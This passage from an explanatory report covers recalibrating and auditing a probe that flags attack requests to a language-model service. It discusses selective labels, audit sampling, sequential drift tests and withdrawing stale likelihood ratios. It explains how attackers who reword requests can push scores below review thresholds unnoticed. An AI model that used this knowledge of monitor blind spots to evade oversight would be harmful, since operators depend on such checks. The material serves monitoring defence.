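Ben-Ami and colleagues explain why methods without labels couldn't have done the same. One common method estimates the new base rate from the share of cases that the classifier calls positive, but here that share was 99%, far above the true rate. Temperature scaling divides the log odds by a constant, which moves every probability towards or away from 50% but never across it, so no segment would change class. Labels don't always help. On five data sets with a balanced base rate, the old threshold was already close to the best one, and refitting it on eight labelled videos made accuracy slightly worse.

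### An audit of recalibrated judges

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, studied the same problem in LLM judges, which are language models that read an answer and state the probability that it is correct. They used 13 judges and eight domains, including mathematics, coding and summarisation, with 40 questions in each domain. They recalibrated a judge on one domain and tested it on another, for a total of 1,176 transfers, including some repeats with answers from a second model.

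The difference in answer accuracy between two domains, such as 80% in one and 50% in the other, did not reliably predict whether calibration would transfer, though a developer might reasonably expect it to. The correlation between this gap and the effect of Platt scaling was 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 with the second model's answers.

An example from the paper shows why. A judge is perfectly calibrated in one domain, where it gives half the answers a 25% probability of being correct and the other half 75%. In a new domain, the answers rated 25% are correct 75% of the time, and vice versa. Overall accuracy is 50% in both domains and the gap is zero, but every stated probability in the new domain is wrong by 50 percentage points.

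A few labels from the new domain were much more useful. This table shows how often recalibration made a judge's probabilities worse than leaving them alone, as measured by the Brier score:

| Method | Fitted on the old domain | Fitted on 16 labelled answers from the new domain |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 34% | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 13% | 9% |

Afrin and Shihab emphasise the contrast between 34% and 9%, but part of the difference comes from switching to a method with one parameter instead of two. Each test also used only 24 answers, so the individual results are noisy.

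Estimating the new base rate from unlabelled scores made calibration worse in 49% of transfers. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration from unlabelled data without further assumptions. Suppose all the new cases look identical, and either 25% or 75% of them are correct. The unlabelled data are the same either way, so any method must give the same estimate, which will be off by at least 25 points in one of the two situations.

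Unlabelled data can still help. *CyberCane* reports that recalibrating on unlabelled mail brought its phishing detector back within budget on one collection. Such a method works when its assumption about what has stayed the same is true, but the operator needs some labels to check that assumption.

### Misses that nobody reviews

Most operators get their labels from reviewers, who see only the cases the probe flagged. Machine-learning researchers call this the selective-label problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to an older problem in medicine, verification bias, which arises when only patients with suspicious results get the definitive test.

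In the worked example, a review threshold of 1.8 sends 577 of the 1,000 attack requests to reviewers. The other 423 never get a label, so a detection rate calculated from reviewed cases alone comes out as 100%. If attackers change their wording and their scores fall by 1, reviewers find 212 attacks instead of 577. The operator could easily conclude that attacks have become rarer, when the probe is missing more of them.

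The score may also influence the labels reviewers assign. Among the 468 requests per million that score about 3, 24 are attacks. If reviewers who see the high score wrongly mark 10% of the innocent requests as attacks, 69 will be recorded as attacks, or 15% instead of the true 5%. A developer who refits the conversion on those labels will roughly triple the LR at that score, and the next reviewers will see this inflated LR when they judge new requests.

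The remedy is to review some unflagged cases as well and to hide the score from reviewers. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), on auditing AI-assigned labels, notes that the common practice of checking only flagged records misses the errors among the rest. It also advises against showing reviewers the outcome under study. For example, someone who can see the salary in a job advert may be more likely to classify a well-paid job as remote. For a probe, the operator can put flagged and unflagged requests in one queue and ask reviewers for a verdict before revealing the score.

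### How many audits it takes

Random audits take a lot of reviewer time when H1 is rare. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and a review threshold of 1.8, reviewers would have to check about 2,280 unflagged requests, on average, to find one missed attack.

| Goal | Random requests from all traffic | Random unflagged requests |
|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of finding at least one attack | 2,995 | 6,800 |
| Find about 10, enough to estimate the rate within a factor of two | 10,000 | 22,800 |
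| Find about 100, enough to estimate it within 20% | 100,000 | 228,000 |

An operator can reduce the auditing work by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. Between scores of 1.0 and 1.8, 1 request in 467 is an attack, compared with 1 in 5,300 below 1.0. Auditing 5,000 requests from each band would find about 12 attacks in total, while auditing 10,000 random unflagged requests would find about 4. The operator must then weight each audited request by the number of requests it represents, which is about 25 in the upper band and 168 in the lower one. *PROBE* (2026), a system for searching large collections with language models, uses the same kind of weighting when it fits a Platt-style calibration.

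The lower band is worth auditing even though it yields little, because if attackers have learned to score below 1.0, the upper band won't show it. Developers can also run known attack requests through the live system at regular intervals. This takes little effort and checks the detection rate for those attacks, but it can't reveal new kinds.

False positives are much easier to monitor, because nearly all live traffic is innocent. In a random sample of 2,000 requests, about 20 should score above 2.33. If 60 do, either innocent requests have started to score higher or attacks have become far more common. Reviewing those 60 will usually show which.

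### Watching for change without constant false alarms

An operator who tests the calibration every day at the 5% significance level should expect about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changes. Sequential tests avoid this by accumulating evidence in a way that stays valid however often the operator checks.

One way to build such a test is to treat it as a series of bets. Suppose 1% of live requests normally exceed the threshold, and the operator wants to know if the rate has risen to 2%. The operator starts with a stake of 1. Each request over the threshold doubles the stake (0.02/0.01), and each request under it shrinks the stake by about 1% (0.98/0.99). The stake is then the likelihood ratio comparing a rate of 2% with a rate of 1%. If the rate is still 1%, the stake doesn't grow on average, and an alarm set at 20 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever going off, however long the test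 runs. If the rate has risen to 2%, the stake reaches 20 after roughly 770 requests.

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) applies this idea to calibration. For each prediction, the method records where the outcome fell within the predicted distribution and ranks that position among the earlier ones. While the calibration is stable, every rank is equally likely. The method bets that the most frequent ranks so far will keep coming up, and it spreads its stake over all possible starting dates for a change.

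In 10,000 simulated streams, Farran's method raised a false alarm in 3.8% and detected the change in the other 96.2%. The average delay was 77 outcomes after a sudden change and 189 after a gradual one, but 1,919 when the change began in one small region and spread. An older method, ADWIN, was faster and had fewer false alarms in this test, though it offers no guarantee for a stream of unlimited length. Farran's method also estimates when the change began, to within about 7 outcomes on average for changes that affected all the data.

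The method needs outcomes, which exist only for reviewed or audited cases. It reacts more slowly after a long stable period, so an operator may want to restart it now and then. It also raises an alarm when calibration improves, and raises none if calibration was bad from the start. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) instead tests whether performance has fallen below an accepted level, which is closer to what most operators want to know.

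The same mathematics can shorten audits. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) uses confidence intervals that stay valid while an audit is in progress, so auditors can stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough. By also choosing which records to check next, the method generally needed substantially fewer checks than competing methods with the same guarantee.

### When to refit and when to withdraw the LR

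A reasonable rule is to keep stating an LR only while recent cases support it:

| Event | Stated LR | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The base rate moves outside the interval in the report | Keep | Update the probabilities and thresholds |
| A new product, language or group of users appears | Withdraw for that traffic | Collect H2 cases from it and refit |
| The company updates or fine-tunes the model | Withdraw before release | Re-run the stored cases, refit and test |
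| A sequential test raises an alarm | Withdraw until someone finds the cause | Review a fresh random sample without showing scores |
| Audits find attacks that score unusually low | Withdraw | Collect new H1 cases and consider retraining the probe |

Between such events, the developer can compare the stated LR with one estimated from fresh cases every few months, and refit if they differ by more than a factor of two. That threshold is a judgement call. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, halving an LR of 55 lowers the probability from 5% to 2.7%, which will seldom change a decision. But a smaller error could matter when the probability is near the threshold for blocking an account.

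Using a separate score conversion for each kind of traffic limits the damage when one conversion fails. *dashi* (2026), which describes a software library for detecting shifts in data, recommends monitoring each source separately, recalibrating locally and restricting use where a model doesn't transfer well enough.

The probe can stay in use after the LR is withdrawn. Reviewers can still review the highest-scoring cases first if the probe still ranks recent cases accurately. The report should show the raw score and state that no current LR is available. A second classifier or a person should take over any decision to pause or block that was automated using the LR.

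### Correcting past reports

By the time anyone notices a change, reviewers will have acted on some wrong numbers. The operator can correct these only if the log contains enough to recalculate them. For each scored request, it should record:

- the raw score, the time, and the versions of the model, the probe and the conversion
- the wording of H1 and H2, the LR, the base rate and the threshold in force
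- the action taken and who received the report
- the reviewer's verdict, whether they saw the score first, and the probability that the request would be chosen for review.

Operators may have to delete users' text after a while to protect privacy, but a score and a few version numbers take up little space and reveal much less than the text.

Suppose the company in the worked example launches its security product on 1 March. On 20 March, a sequential test raises an alarm and dates the change to 2 March. The developer labels new cases, refits the conversion and recalculates every report since the launch. For a score of 3, the LR drops from 55 to 6 and the probability from 5% to 0.6%. An LR of 6 is still slightly above the minimum of 5 for a review, so those reviews were justified. Pausing a task required an LR of 100, and many pauses since the launch probably no longer meet that threshold.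 The operator should reopen those cases first and tell the people who received the original reports.

Errors in the other direction need correcting too. If an update lowered the scores of attack requests, the operator can apply the new conversion to the logged scores and send reviewers any past request whose converted score now exceeds the threshold. In both cases, the log should keep the original report alongside the dated correction, so that an investigator can see what the reviewer knew at the time.
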